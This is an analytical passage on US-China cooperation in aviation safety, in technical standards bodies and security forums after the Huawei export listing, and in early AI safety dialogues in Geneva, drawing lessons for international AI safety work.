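The programme occasionally worked on policy. In 2008 it published a report on regional and private flying that proposed special zones where China could test looser airspace rules before changing the national ones, much as it had tested market economics in special economic zones. The CAAC announced three trial zones the following year. AmCham China's history says these were identical to the ones in the report, but also that the programme was part of a wider effort and that the regulator's motives are hard to establish.

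In November 2015, the CAAC's deputy administrator and the programme's co-chair from Boeing signed a separate memorandum on safety. Both sides promised to share best practices, technology and know-how, with priority for airline flight operations. A symposium in Chengdu followed within days. According to He, writing for the chamber, more than 230 people attended and Boeing supplied about 40 of the presenters and panellists.

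One of its main subjects was the safety management system, a routine for finding hazards before they cause an accident. An airline collects reports from its pilots and mechanics, along with data that its aircraft record on ordinary flights. It looks for patterns, such as a runway where crews often approach too fast, and ranks them by how likely and how severe the harm would be. Someone fixes each serious problem, and someone else later checks whether the fix worked. The system depends on people admitting mistakes, so it works badly where pilots expect to be punished for reporting them.

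In their feedback, participants asked for more detail and specific examples, including from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an American group in which the FAA and industry study accident and flight data together and agree on remedies. They also wanted Chinese airlines and the CAAC to present more of the material. The CAAC asked for two symposiums the next year, one on airlines and one on private and business flying. These requests suggest that Chinese officials found the meetings useful and that Americans did most of the talking at the first one.

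The programme therefore shared methods for organising a regulator, running an airport and learning from near-misses. Much of this was already in public FAA guidance, and the programme added people who had used it and could answer questions. None of the chamber's accounts describes either side handing over pooled flight data or confidential accident files.

Accident information moves through a treaty channel between governments, which does not need the programme. An annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, allows the country where an aircraft was designed and built to take part in investigating a crash. When a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, American investigators travelled to China under that rule, with advisers from Boeing and the FAA, and a laboratory in Washington helped to read the recorders. This was the most sensitive exchange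 between the two aviation systems, and it took place while relations were poor.

### The accident record

Chinese airlines used to crash often. Three accidents between July 1992 and June 1994, at Nanjing, Guilin and Xi'an, killed more than 400 people. Two more in April and May 2002 killed 241, though Chinese investigators blamed one of them on a passenger who started a fire.

From the programme's founding in 2004 to the end of 2024, airlines from mainland China had three fatal airliner crashes:

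| Date | Airline and place | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | China Eastern, Baotou | 55 |
| August 2010 | Henan Airlines, Yichun | 44 |
| March 2022 | China Eastern, near Wuzhou | 132 |

That makes 231 deaths in two decades, fewer than in those two months of 2002. Between the second and third crashes, Chinese airlines went more than eleven years without a fatal airliner accident. Passenger numbers also rose from about 120 million in 2004 to 730 million in 2024, a figure from the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. Deaths per passenger therefore fell much more steeply than total deaths.

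It is unclear how much of the improvement in safety the programme caused, because several other explanations fit the timing equally well. American safety help began before the programme did. Its director, Geoffrey Jackson, has said that the US government was already working on safety in China before 2004. Chinese airlines had been replacing Soviet-designed aircraft with newer Boeings and Airbuses since the 1990s. In 2002 the CAAC gave up its ownership of the big airlines and became more purely a regulator. Chinese officials could also slow an airline's growth if they thought it was expanding too fast for its crews.

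The two governments also dealt with each other directly, signing a safety agreement in October 2005. It allowed each country's regulator to study the other's standards and then accept its approvals of aircraft, simulators, repair shops and crew training, one field at a time. FAA's *Agreement for Promotion of Aviation Safety* required the regulators to settle written procedures for each field before any acceptance took effect, and it allowed either government to leave with sixty days' notice. In 2017 the regulators agreed on procedures for aircraft designs and parts. The programme then ran workshops on those procedures, so part of its work was helping to implement the agreement.

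Safety management systems also came from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that required its members to make airlines adopt them from 2009. China would have introduced them without AmCham China, though a rule doesn't ensure that managers know how to follow it. Europeans were teaching too. EASA's *EU and China close their aviation partnership project* (2024) reports more than 120 activities in an EU project with the CAAC that began in 2016.

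Three crashes are also too few to support precise conclusions. The 2022 accident accounts for more than half the deaths in the period. Two years after that accident, the CAAC said it had found no fault in the aircraft before take-off, but it did not name a cause. American officials had told reporters in 2022 that the flight data suggested someone in the cockpit had put the aircraft into its dive. If so, courses on air traffic and maintenance could have done little to prevent it.

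The CAAC credited the programme with helping to increase safety, capacity and efficiency. This is some evidence of its value, but the training was free and the praise appeared in the host's magazine. A fair guess is that the programme helped Chinese managers adopt good practices somewhat sooner and with fewer mistakes. Nobody seems to have tried to measure this. The agency that paid for the training published figures for exports but not for accidents avoided.

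### Trade war, grounding and pandemic

The programme's first serious test came in 2018, when the United States and China began raising tariffs on each other's goods. American funding continued at first, with new grants well into the trade war. For the fiscal year from October 2018 to September 2019, USTDA's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) lists about $1.44 million for the chamber's fund, to train Chinese airport staff, air traffic managers and executives, and about $208,000 for the FAA's part in the work.

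The grants then stopped, and the full list in USTDA's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) has no entry for China. A White House budget document described in The Spectator's *Trump slashed aid to China by 52 percent* recorded that the agency had ended its operations in the country, so the pandemic alone does not explain the change. USTDA also launched a similar aviation programme for Southeast Asia, which it announced in Hanoi.

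There is no sign that the funding resumed. USTDA is still reasonably well funded, with $87 million from Congress for 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Trade and Development Agency* (2026) describes it as now wanting foreign buyers to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives, in transport among other fields. The programme did get a smaller grant from the US Embassy to teach Chinese schoolchildren about aviation. The Office of Senator Joni Ernst's *millions of tax dollars sent to china hidden from public scrutiny* included even this grant in a critical list of American spending in China.

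The Boeing 737 MAX caused a public break between the CAAC, which the programme taught, and both of the programme's chairs. After crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, the CAAC was the first major regulator to ground the aircraft. The FAA, which was still calling it airworthy at the time, grounded it two days later. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023, two years after American ones.

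The programme played no visible part in the grounding or in the aircraft's return. It continued afterwards, and its joint symposiums with the CAAC were still running in 2024. But the episode shows a weakness in the arrangement, which is that a manufacturer training a regulator is poorly placed to warn it about a flaw in the manufacturer's own aircraft. The CAAC protected Chinese passengers by acting on its own judgement, against the FAA's advice at the time.

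Work continued during the pandemic. The two regulators and the programme held a dialogue on airports in January 2021, as AmCham China (2021) reported. That October, more than 200 people attended a cargo safety forum in Shenzhen, according to AmCham China's *The Aviation Cooperation Program Co-hosts the International Aviation Logistics Safety Forum* (2021).

The eighth airline safety symposium took place in March 2023, weeks after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. AmCham China reported 230 attendees and speakers from the FAA and the CAAC. The ninth, in Haikou that November, was about the same size and covered engine monitoring and failure prediction. According to AmCham China, the CAAC's chief safety inspector called the programme an important channel between the two industries. AmCham China also reported that 120 people met in Qingdao in September 2024 to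 discuss how regulators certify aircraft. The next month, the US ambassador hosted a reception for the programme's twentieth anniversary.

Unlike the military hotlines, these meetings continued through a dispute over a balloon and a long freeze in aircraft sales. They were fairly easy to sustain because no one had to reveal secrets, and a country can send its engineers to a maintenance lecture even when it is furious with the other country.

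Trade and investment restrictions have affected the aviation industry without closing the programme. In 2021 the US government barred Americans from investing in AVIC, one of the programme's Chinese partners, because of its military work. That order covers shares and bonds and does not stop AVIC's engineers from attending a symposium. In May 2025, during another round of the trade war, Washington suspended licences to supply engine technology for the C919, China's new airliner, and restored them that July. Beijing had also stopped its airlines from accepting Boeing aircraft for about a month. Each government targeted the other's aircraft sales, but neither seems to have thought the safety lectures worth targeting.

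The programme still exists, but it has become harder to say what it does. Its last well-documented symposiums were in 2024. In December 2026 Jackson was giving interviews as its executive director at the Zhuhai air show, according to *中美航空合作项目执行总监：中国航空业发展取得了历史性成就* (Feng, 2026), a report for a Chinese state broadcaster. He praised China's safety record and said that exchanges now centred on sharing experience and matching each side's needs. The report shows that the programme has a director and good relations with its hosts, but it is not evidence that a course or joint safety project is under way.

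### "Team USA"

The American side built this intermediary, so it had no need to capture it. Jackson calls it "Team USA" in an interview with Tangen in *Navigating Cooperation and Competition*. According to the programme's page, members can expect to meet senior Chinese officials and to have staff who "represent your interests". The FAA runs similar programmes in other countries, and the goals in its *Aviation Cooperation Program* (2022) include not only safer operations but also greater awareness of American technology, product standards and services. USTDA presented its visits to the programme as a way to create market access for American businesses.

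This affects what Chinese trainees hear. When American experts studied snow clearance at Harbin's airport in 2016, the project was meant both to improve winter operations and to share American technologies. A Chinese manager could reasonably wonder whether the advice to buy a particular machine reflected engineering judgment or an interest in selling it. It probably reflected both, and it may have been good advice.

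The CAAC had some protection against its teachers' bias because it knew who they were, chose many of the subjects, and could compare what they said with what Airbus, European regulators and the UN agency told it. A buyer with two competing suppliers is in a decent position to learn from both. The bias did most harm where the CAAC could not check what it was told, as with the details of a new aircraft's software.

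The companies argue that their commercial interest led them to fund the safety work and keep it going. Events after 2020 support them. The US government withdrew its training grants, but Boeing was still sponsoring the symposiums in 2023, although it had not delivered a single MAX to a Chinese airline since the grounding. Two days of sessions on engine failures teach participants about the subject, even if the sponsorship could also be called lobbying because Boeing badly wanted to resume deliveries. A programme that relied on goodwill between the governments or on US government funding would probably have ended in 2020.

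Commercial money seems to have preserved the symposiums, which cost less because they need little more than a hotel and some volunteers. The courses that took young officials to the United States had relied on USTDA grants. Jackson still praised the courses in 2024, but it is unclear how many classes ran after the grants ended.

American companies also don't want the same thing from China on every question. Jackson said in 2024 that both countries' airlines wanted more flights between the two countries. But in September 2026 the group representing American, Delta and United opposed Air China's request for additional flights to New York and Washington, as China Economic Review's *US airlines refuse Air China bid to increase US-China flights* (2026) reported. Chinese airlines can take a shorter route through Russian airspace, which is closed to American ones. Delta and United had supported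 the programme's safety symposium in 2023. They helped a competitor's mechanics and still opposed its request for more flights, which suggests that safety can stay separate from a commercial dispute if the people involved want it to.

One problem with applying this to AI is that Chinese developers are not customers of the American ones. Boeing gains when Chinese airlines fly safely, because a crash of one of its aircraft is bad for Boeing whoever caused it, and a country with safe airports and enough trained controllers can buy more aircraft. An American AI developer has no such stake in DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose models compete with its own. If it taught them to test their models better, they could release those models sooner and win customers. The leading American developers do not offer their models in China, so they have no Chinese market to protect.

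Some companies are closer to Boeing's position. Chipmakers would like to sell to AI developers in both countries, and insurers and multinational firms may come to depend on models from both. These companies might pay for safety training or common test methods. However, export controls limit what chipmakers can sell, and insurers know much less about how models work than Boeing knows about its aircraft. AI developers would also suffer if a rival's accident turned the public or regulators against the whole industry, but that gives them a weaker motive to cooperate than an order for a hundred aircraft gives Boeing.

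Aviation may soon look more like AI, with American and Chinese companies competing directly. China's C919 has carried passengers since 2023 and competes with the 737, and Jackson expects more competition from Chinese manufacturers. American companies supply many of the C919's parts and still want it to fly safely, but Boeing has less reason to teach a country that builds its own airliners. If Boeing is still paying for the symposiums after the C919 has taken a large share of its Chinese orders, the case for commercially funded safety work between competitors will be much stronger.

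## Standards bodies and a security forum after the United States listed Huawei

In standards bodies, companies, experts or national delegations agree on published technical specifications. American and Chinese engineers work in them as equals, whereas AmCham China's aviation programme had American teachers and Chinese students. A phone from Shenzhen works on a network in Texas because rival manufacturers wrote the specifications that the phone and the network both follow.

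On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and 68 of the company's affiliates outside the United States to its Entity List. Discussing unpublished technology with Huawei's engineers could then require a licence. Huawei took part in hundreds of standards groups, according to Gesmer Updegrove, an American law firm that advises many of them. The groups' American members had to decide within days whether they could stay in working groups with Huawei.

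The listing makes a rough natural experiment, because the same rule began to apply to the same company on the same day in five bodies that work differently. But five is a small sample, and the bodies also differed in how nervous their lawyers were.

### What each body did

| Body | Legal seat | How open its technical work is | What it did about Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE, an association of engineers | New York corporation | Open conferences and standards meetings, confidential peer review | Kept Huawei's staff away from unpublished papers for 11 days |
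| IETF, which writes internet protocols | United States | Anyone can take part and read everything | Nothing |
| Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies Wi-Fi devices | United States | Mostly for members | Restricted Huawei's participation for about a week |
| 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards | None of its own; support staff in France | Members attend, but specifications and meeting papers are public | Nothing formally, though American members avoided informal contact |
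| FIRST, a forum of computer security teams | United States | Confidential exchange among members | Suspended Huawei in September 2019 |

IEEE runs more than 1,800 conferences and other events a year, publishes journals and writes standards. On 22 May, IEEE (2019) issued instructions for dealing with anyone employed or sponsored by a listed organisation. Huawei's engineers could remain members, submit papers, speak at open conferences and attend meetings about elections or logistics. They could not see other people's manuscripts before acceptance or join closed technical discussions, because both involve unpublished technical information. They also could not order items such as an IEEE coffee mug from the United States.

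The China Computer Federation, a large Chinese society of computer scientists, suspended cooperation with IEEE's communications society in protest. IEEE sought clarification from the Commerce Department, and on 2 June it issued new instructions that let Huawei's employees review and edit papers again. The law had not changed in the 11 days between the two sets of instructions, but IEEE had decided that the exemption for published information also covered the process that leads to publication.

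Closed technical discussions remained off limits, so the definition of an open meeting mattered. In a Q&A issued the same day, IEEE said that an open meeting charges no more than a reasonable fee, aims to let all interested and technically qualified people attend, and lets attendees take notes. IEEE-SA, the association's standards arm, said its standards meetings were open to anyone who paid the fee.

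The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) had an easier decision. Anyone can join its mailing lists and read its drafts, and it publishes its standards free online. Its administrative company, IETF LLC, is based in the United States and must obey American law. But in *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019), the chair of the company's board concluded that the export rules were "largely inapplicable" to such public work, and the IETF kept its existing practices.

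The Wi-Fi Alliance tests whether devices work together. It has more than 500 members, and most of the leading ones are American, according to Zafar's *Huawei Temporarily Suspended By WiFi Alliance, Denying It A Say In Standards*. The alliance restricted Huawei's participation in activities covered by the Commerce Department's order but did not revoke its membership. About a week later, the alliance restored Huawei's position, as did the associations behind SD memory cards and Bluetooth, YugaTech reported. Huawei itself withdrew from JEDEC, which writes standards for memory chips.

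3GPP is a partnership of seven regional standards organisations, one Chinese and one American, and is unusual in not being a legal entity. Its spokesman described its approach as "business-as-usual" when asked about Huawei in June 2019 (Dano, 2019, *5G Standards Group Struggles to Balance Tech with Politics*). Official meetings continued, but Intel, Qualcomm and other American companies had generally told their staff to avoid informal conversations with Huawei employees. Huawei reportedly went further and refused to deal with American citizens who worked for foreign phone companies.

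The loss of informal conversation mattered. Mike Thelander, an analyst who follows 3GPP closely, wrote that engineers often settle contentious matters in the hallway during coffee breaks. 3GPP did not break down, though analysts at the investment bank Jefferies had thought there was a high risk that it would. In 2022 it finished the set of standards it had just begun at the time, with Huawei and the American companies still taking part. The damage from losing those conversations was therefore either small or temporary.

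### Why published work was safer

Four of the five bodies were American, which explains why they all had to worry. Their responses ranged from no action to suspension, so where they were legally based cannot explain the differences between them. Those differences match how open each body's work was much more closely.

The export rules exempt freely available information, and restricting it would achieve little because Huawei can download it. They also exempt material that an author submits for open publication. A week after the listing, the Linux Foundation (2019), which hosts open-source software projects, relied on these exemptions to explain why the rules did not apply to most of the software its projects publish.

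Whether an American company needs a licence to share technical information with Huawei depends on who else can read it. Suppose an engineer at an American chipmaker describes a new way to save battery power. If she posts the description to a public mailing list, anyone can read it, and nobody needs to check who is subscribed. If she uploads it to a members-only website and a Huawei engineer opens it, her company may have exported it without a licence.

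An open body also avoids having to track the Entity List. A closed body has to know who employs each participant, check those employers against a list that changes several times a year, and decide what to do when a match appears mid-project. Many lawyers would rather exclude the member than do this work.

Basing a standards body outside the United States gives it limited protection from American law. 3GPP's support staff in France did not have to expel anyone, but its American members still had to obey American law wherever they met. A standards body that moved to Switzerland would take its office out of American jurisdiction, but Intel and Qualcomm would still be subject to American law.

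Openness has a serious drawback for safety work, though. An engineer who finds a hole in widely used software normally tells the maker first, because publishing immediately would help attackers before anyone could fix it. Publishing a new way to make an AI model ignore its safeguards carries the same risk. The most urgent safety information therefore tends to be shared privately at first, which is the kind of sharing that caused the trouble with Huawei.

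### Four attempts to repair the rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, first eased the restrictions within days of the listing. On 20 May 2019 it issued a temporary licence for certain dealings with Huawei, including contact necessary for developing 5G standards in a recognised international body.

This covered only 5G and implied that engineers had needed permission all along. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standards work in the United States, disagreed, writing to BIS in June that open standards discussions were not subject to the export rules. ANSI's *Commerce Department Extends Waiver to US Companies for Limited Business with Huawei* (2019) reports that BIS extended the temporary licence in August but removed the 5G clause, saying that the existing rules were sufficient.

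BIS then published guidance that made closed work look riskier. Its *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development Context* (August 2019) gave examples of activities that required permission if they involved a listed company and controlled technology, including joining a non-public working group, sharing files in a members-only repository, demonstrating a prototype privately, and circulating a draft not intended for publication. The opinion also applied to listed entities other than Huawei.

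American companies became more careful, which did not help the United States. Many standards bodies moved to make their work "EAR-free", or outside the Export Administration Regulations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Revises Export Controls on Huawei*. Huawei could go on contributing, but BIS later acknowledged that American companies had stopped sharing information in some international bodies and that organisers had begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

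In June 2020 BIS made a more lasting change, again allowing Americans to give Huawei low-level technology without a licence in order to develop a standard, provided that no licence would have been needed before the listing. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage*, this restored the pre-listing rules for standards work but not for ordinary business. The department also withdrew the August 2019 opinion. Edison Lee, an analyst at Jefferies, told the South China Morning Post that the change was not a friendly gesture. He thought Washington had realised that it was too late and too expensive for any country to develop its own 5G standard.

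The 2020 rule still had two large gaps. It covered Huawei but not the hundreds of other listed organisations, and it left out many industry consortia because they did not fit a government definition based on traditional standards organisations. In September 2022 BIS extended the exemption to organisations listed under the main provision of the Entity List. It also made the exemption depend on what the participants were doing rather than on what kind of body was meeting. Gesmer Updegrove told its clients that the change gave them virtually everything they had asked for.

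By then BIS had listed more than 400 organisations under other provisions, which the 2022 exemption did not reach. In July 2024 it tried again. Under the rule that BIS (2024) published, qualifying technology and software fall outside the export regulations altogether, whichever Commerce list the recipient is on. A release qualifies if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The technology or software belongs to a low-control category. It may be "EAR99", which means that the regulations apply to it but no entry on the control list describes it. It may be on the list for anti-terrorism reasons only. Or it may be one of several specified kinds of encryption software or technology.
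2. The release is for a "standards-related activity", and either the standard is already published or the participants intend to publish it.

The rule defines these activities broadly. Participants may write, revise, interpret or apply a standard, whether voluntary or compulsory, and check whether a product complies with it. Earlier versions had left companies unsure whether they could still discuss a standard after its publication, when most product testing happens.

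BIS also addressed consortia's concern about whether a standard counts as published if only members can read it. BIS said it can, provided any interested member of the public could join, even if they must pay dues. An invitation-only club would have a much harder time meeting this test.

Much remains controlled despite the exemption. *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the exemption does not cover more sensitive technology or anything under the separate arms-export rules. The exemption also does not cover ordinary commercial work or technical exchange that isn't intended to develop a standard, and it does not lift the Treasury's sanctions.

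For AI safety, the low-control condition could matter as much as the publication condition. Engineers writing a public standard could probably share with a listed Chinese laboratory a general method for scoring a model's answers. But the control list puts some hacking tools and some know-how about dangerous pathogens above the low-control levels, so a draft test containing either would not qualify just because the engineers planned to publish the final standard.

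BIS issued the 2024 rule as an interim one, which took effect immediately while the public could still comment. BIS can revise it, so a standards body that wants to rely on it in late 2026 should check the current text. BIS wanted American companies to keep their leading position in standards, and it considered losing that position a greater risk than releasing some low-level technology to listed companies. Cooperation with China was a by-product. If officials came to believe that the exemption helped Chinese companies more than American ones, the same reasoning would count against keeping it.

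### FIRST

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is much more like an AI incident channel than the standards bodies are. Its members are the teams that governments and companies call when someone breaks into their computers. Members have included Cisco, Google, Apple and China's Alibaba, according to Udemans of the news site TechNode. TechTheLead reported that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre were also members.

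FIRST's members share information to identify attacks and software vulnerabilities quickly and stop them from spreading, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei suspended from global forum aimed at combating cybersecurity breaches*. A team that finds new malware on its network can warn the others, which can then check theirs for it. Much of this information would be useless or harmful if the sender had to publish it first.

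In September 2019 FIRST suspended Huawei's membership, saying that changes in American export rules had left it no choice. IEEE and the Wi-Fi Alliance had readmitted Huawei to most of their work three months earlier. In the meantime BIS had published its opinion on closed exchanges with listed companies. The opinion was formally about standards, but a lawyer would have worried that its description of a members-only document store also fit FIRST.

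FIRST plainly did not want to do this, but the Entity List overrode the judgement of the people running the forum. FIRST expressed regret, promised to work with both Huawei and the American authorities, and called for security teams to be free to cooperate even when governments impose sanctions.

The suspension cut Huawei off from the forum's private information, including reports about malicious software. TechTheLead thought Huawei might release security fixes more slowly as a result. Slower fixes would also have been a problem for the phone companies in many countries that ran their networks on Huawei equipment. FIRST's members also lost information, because they could no longer count on Huawei to report through the forum what it saw on those networks.

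Nobody has shown that a particular attack spread because of the suspension. Huawei could still read public warnings and talk directly to security teams outside the United States. It is unclear when and how the suspension ended. The damage may have been modest, but the case shows that a neutral forum for urgent warnings can quickly lose a member for reasons unconnected to the member's conduct there.

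The later exemptions for standards work would solve only part of FIRST's problem. FIRST also publishes standards, including a widely used system for scoring the severity of software flaws, and Huawei's engineers could help revise that system under the 2024 rule. But the exemptions would not cover a private warning about a live attack, because that is not part of writing or applying a standard.

Standards organisations raised this gap with BIS before the 2024 rule. One complained that when it could not share information with listed companies, it lost time-sensitive news about cyber incidents and a chance to discuss solutions. Another warned that listed companies might not disclose vulnerabilities they had discovered. BIS said it understood the security implications and then widened the exemption for standards, but the final text contains no exemption for incident sharing.

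Some warnings would be lawful anyway. The export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce, use or repair an item, or for similar purposes. A warning that someone is attacking a company's servers from certain addresses probably does not meet that definition, but a detailed account of how the attack works and how to change the software to stop it might. A cautious American company could therefore send the warning but hesitate to send the detailed account, which the recipient needs to fix the problem.

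### Companies that listed companies own

A separate rule could draw many more Chinese organisations into the same difficulty. A listing did not automatically cover the named company's subsidiaries until 29 September 2025, when BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least half (Paul, Weiss, *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of Export Controls “Affiliates” Rule*, 2025). If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a laboratory and another owns 25 per cent, the laboratory falls under the rule even though it is not listed itself.

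The change was in force for only six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, under a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. China answered with a two-month extension of its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations that it had listed in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Unless the two governments renew the arrangement, the American restrictions will return in January 2027.

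Under IEEE's 2019 guidance, an engineer at an unlisted Huawei subsidiary could take part freely as an individual. IEEE treated the engineer as representing Huawei only in projects whose members are companies, because a parent company can take over its subsidiary's seat in those projects and direct its vote. The affiliates rule would treat a majority-owned subsidiary as restricted in both cases.

Work that qualifies for the 2024 standards exemption should be safe from this, because the export regulations don't apply to it. A private forum for AI incidents would be more exposed. Its staff would have to find out who owns each Chinese member, and Chinese technology companies can be owned through several layers of holding companies and state funds. With only two months' notice of whether the rule will return, a cautious forum might stop inviting companies whose ownership it cannot check.

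### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

NeurIPS, one of the largest academic conferences on AI, shows how an organisation can exclude people the law does not require it to exclude. On 23 March 2026 its organisers published a handbook for authors, saying that American sanctions and trade restrictions left the conference "unable to accept or publish submissions" from sanctioned institutions, as quoted in The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

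The handbook linked to the US Treasury's search tool for its sanctions lists. The journalist Eduardo Baptista reported that in previous years NeurIPS had excluded only organisations on the Treasury's main blocking list. The search tool also covers other lists, some with much narrower effects. One is for the investment ban that covers Huawei, the AI company SenseTime and the aircraft maker AVIC. That ban does not affect whether an American may review papers by these companies' employees.

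Authors in China had presented more papers at NeurIPS in 2025 than authors in the United States, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). This helps to explain why the response in China was swift. The China Computer Federation, which had protested against IEEE in 2019, called for a boycott. Some researchers elsewhere also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review papers that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

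The organisers backed down on 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook. NeurIPS (2026), an apology still on the conference's front page, blamed a misunderstanding between the NeurIPS foundation and its lawyers, and said the link covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. The current handbook covers institutional eligibility in one line, which refers readers to US State Department guidelines and may do little to reassure authors at listed Chinese universities.

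On the day of the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's official umbrella body for scientific societies, stopped funding scholars to attend NeurIPS. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST also said it would no longer count papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. It did not forbid submissions, and it left some room for Chinese scientific societies to recognise the work.

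CAST kept to this position after the apology. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared taking part would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. It is unclear how many stayed away. The organising committee still includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group, so the break was not complete.

The main conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris. Holding it in Australia may help researchers who cannot easily get American visas, but the Californian foundation that runs it must follow American sanctions law there too. Some researchers suggested moving the foundation out of the United States. That would have removed the problem with the handbook, though American reviewers and sponsors would still have their own legal duties.

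NeurIPS could have avoided the dispute by studying earlier cases. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, according to The Transmitter. In 2019 IEEE restricted Huawei's reviewers, then lifted the restrictions in 11 days. In each case, people treated ordinary scholarly work as a possible sanctions offence until someone read the rules more carefully. A professor at an American university told The Wire China that everyone "tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side".

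The wider relationship was already weakening. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million scientific publications and found that collaboration on AI between China and the United States peaked in 2019, the year of the Huawei listing. The listing is only one possible cause. American investigations of Chinese scientists, visa restrictions and then the pandemic also discouraged joint work.

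### Who steers these bodies

American officials often worry that China will capture standards bodies by filling meetings with its companies. BIS made a similar charge in its 2024 rule, accusing adversarial countries of coordinating and subsidising standards work to benefit their own industries. It gave no figures on votes or chairs, and it had an interest in the argument because it was explaining why American companies needed to return to the meetings.

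The concern has some basis. In 3GPP, several subsidiaries of a large company can be separate members, each with its own vote. Parent companies can steer their subsidiaries' votes in some IEEE projects too. A government can increase its companies' numbers at meetings by paying them to attend, and people who attend every meeting tend to end up running the meetings.

Formal rules make it hard for one country to dominate 3GPP. Its groups try to reach consensus, and a proposal that goes to a vote needs 71 per cent of the votes cast. In 2021 a Huawei employee chaired one of the three top technical groups and an employee of the American chipmaker Qualcomm chaired another. A chair can influence the agenda and the pace of a discussion, but neither China nor the United States held all the important positions.

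The best-known 5G dispute shows both national pressure and its limits. In 2016 3GPP had to choose methods for correcting errors in radio signals, and Qualcomm and Huawei favoured different ones. Lenovo, a Chinese company, at first supported Qualcomm's preferred method for carrying data. 3GPP eventually compromised, adopting that method for data and Huawei's for control signals.

Lenovo's vote shows that Chinese companies did not always act as a bloc. But when Chinese internet users learned of it in 2018, many attacked Lenovo as unpatriotic. Lenovo's founder publicly defended the company, and Huawei thanked Lenovo for its support in the later vote. A manager at another Chinese company could easily have concluded that voting with Huawei would be safer next time.

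American companies also have influence. They are the largest group among the Wi-Fi Alliance's leading members, and American engineers helped build the IETF and IEEE. BIS has said openly that it wants to preserve American leadership. The resulting standards can still be good, and Huawei can still benefit from them. Huawei has spent a great deal of money and effort on staying involved, which suggests that it finds the process reasonably fair, or at least better than working alone.

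The events of 2019 and 2026 suggest that countries can steer an organization in ways that counting votes and chairs would not reveal. The United States removed Huawei from FIRST without winning a vote or appointing an official there, because the forum had to follow American law. China's CAST had no control over NeurIPS, but it could make attendance less attractive by withdrawing travel money and academic credit. An AI safety body could therefore split its board evenly between the two countries and still be vulnerable to pressure from both.

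## Geneva: private talks between AI companies and jointly written AI standards

FIRST and the standards bodies affected by Huawei's listing long predate concerns about language models. American and Chinese organisations have also tried to work together on AI itself, and three of those efforts are connected to Geneva. In 2023 a private mediator brought staff of North American AI developers there to meet Chinese experts. In 2024 a non-profit called the World Digital Technology Academy published security tests for language models during a UN meeting in the city. The oldest effort is a committee on AI standards run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva.

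Geneva suits such work because China and the United States both keep large missions to the United Nations there, so an expert from either country can visit without having to explain the trip.

### The closed meetings of 2023

On 11 January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The North American side sent scientists and policy specialists. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reported that the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions. Google DeepMind knew about the talks but did not attend. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) noted that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were also absent.

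Almost everything publicly known about the meetings comes from that one newspaper report, which quoted mostly unnamed participants. They said the talks covered the risks of advanced AI, investment in safety research, technical cooperation and policy proposals. One participant said nobody could set international standards on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) without agreement among "this set of actors".

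But several of the necessary participants were missing. The American companies could describe how their own models behaved, while most of the Chinese guests could speak only as scholars. Tsinghua has ties to industry, and the developer Zhipu grew out of it, but a professor cannot commit a company to anything. DeepSeek, now one of China's leading developers, was founded in the same month as the first meeting. Each side could therefore learn what the other's experts feared, but the talks were a poor setting for developers to compare unpublished results, and none of the accounts mentions anyone doing so.

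Accounts differ on the governments' role. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that an unnamed negotiator said the organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand. Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, says only that the White House was aware of the planning. Firstpost described the governments' role as "support", which goes further than the negotiator's reported words. Officials often prefer just to know about such talks. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that unofficial dialogues let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability".

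The convener, the Shaikh Group, had no obvious stake in AI. It mostly mediates conflicts in the Middle East and North Africa. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, had worked for the UN, directed Brookings' centre in Doha, and headed policy and research in the office of the Qatari emir's consort, according to the World Economic Forum's *Salman Shaikh*. Shaikh told the Financial Times that the group saw a chance to bring together important American and Chinese actors and to draw attention to the risks and opportunities of AI models in use worldwide.

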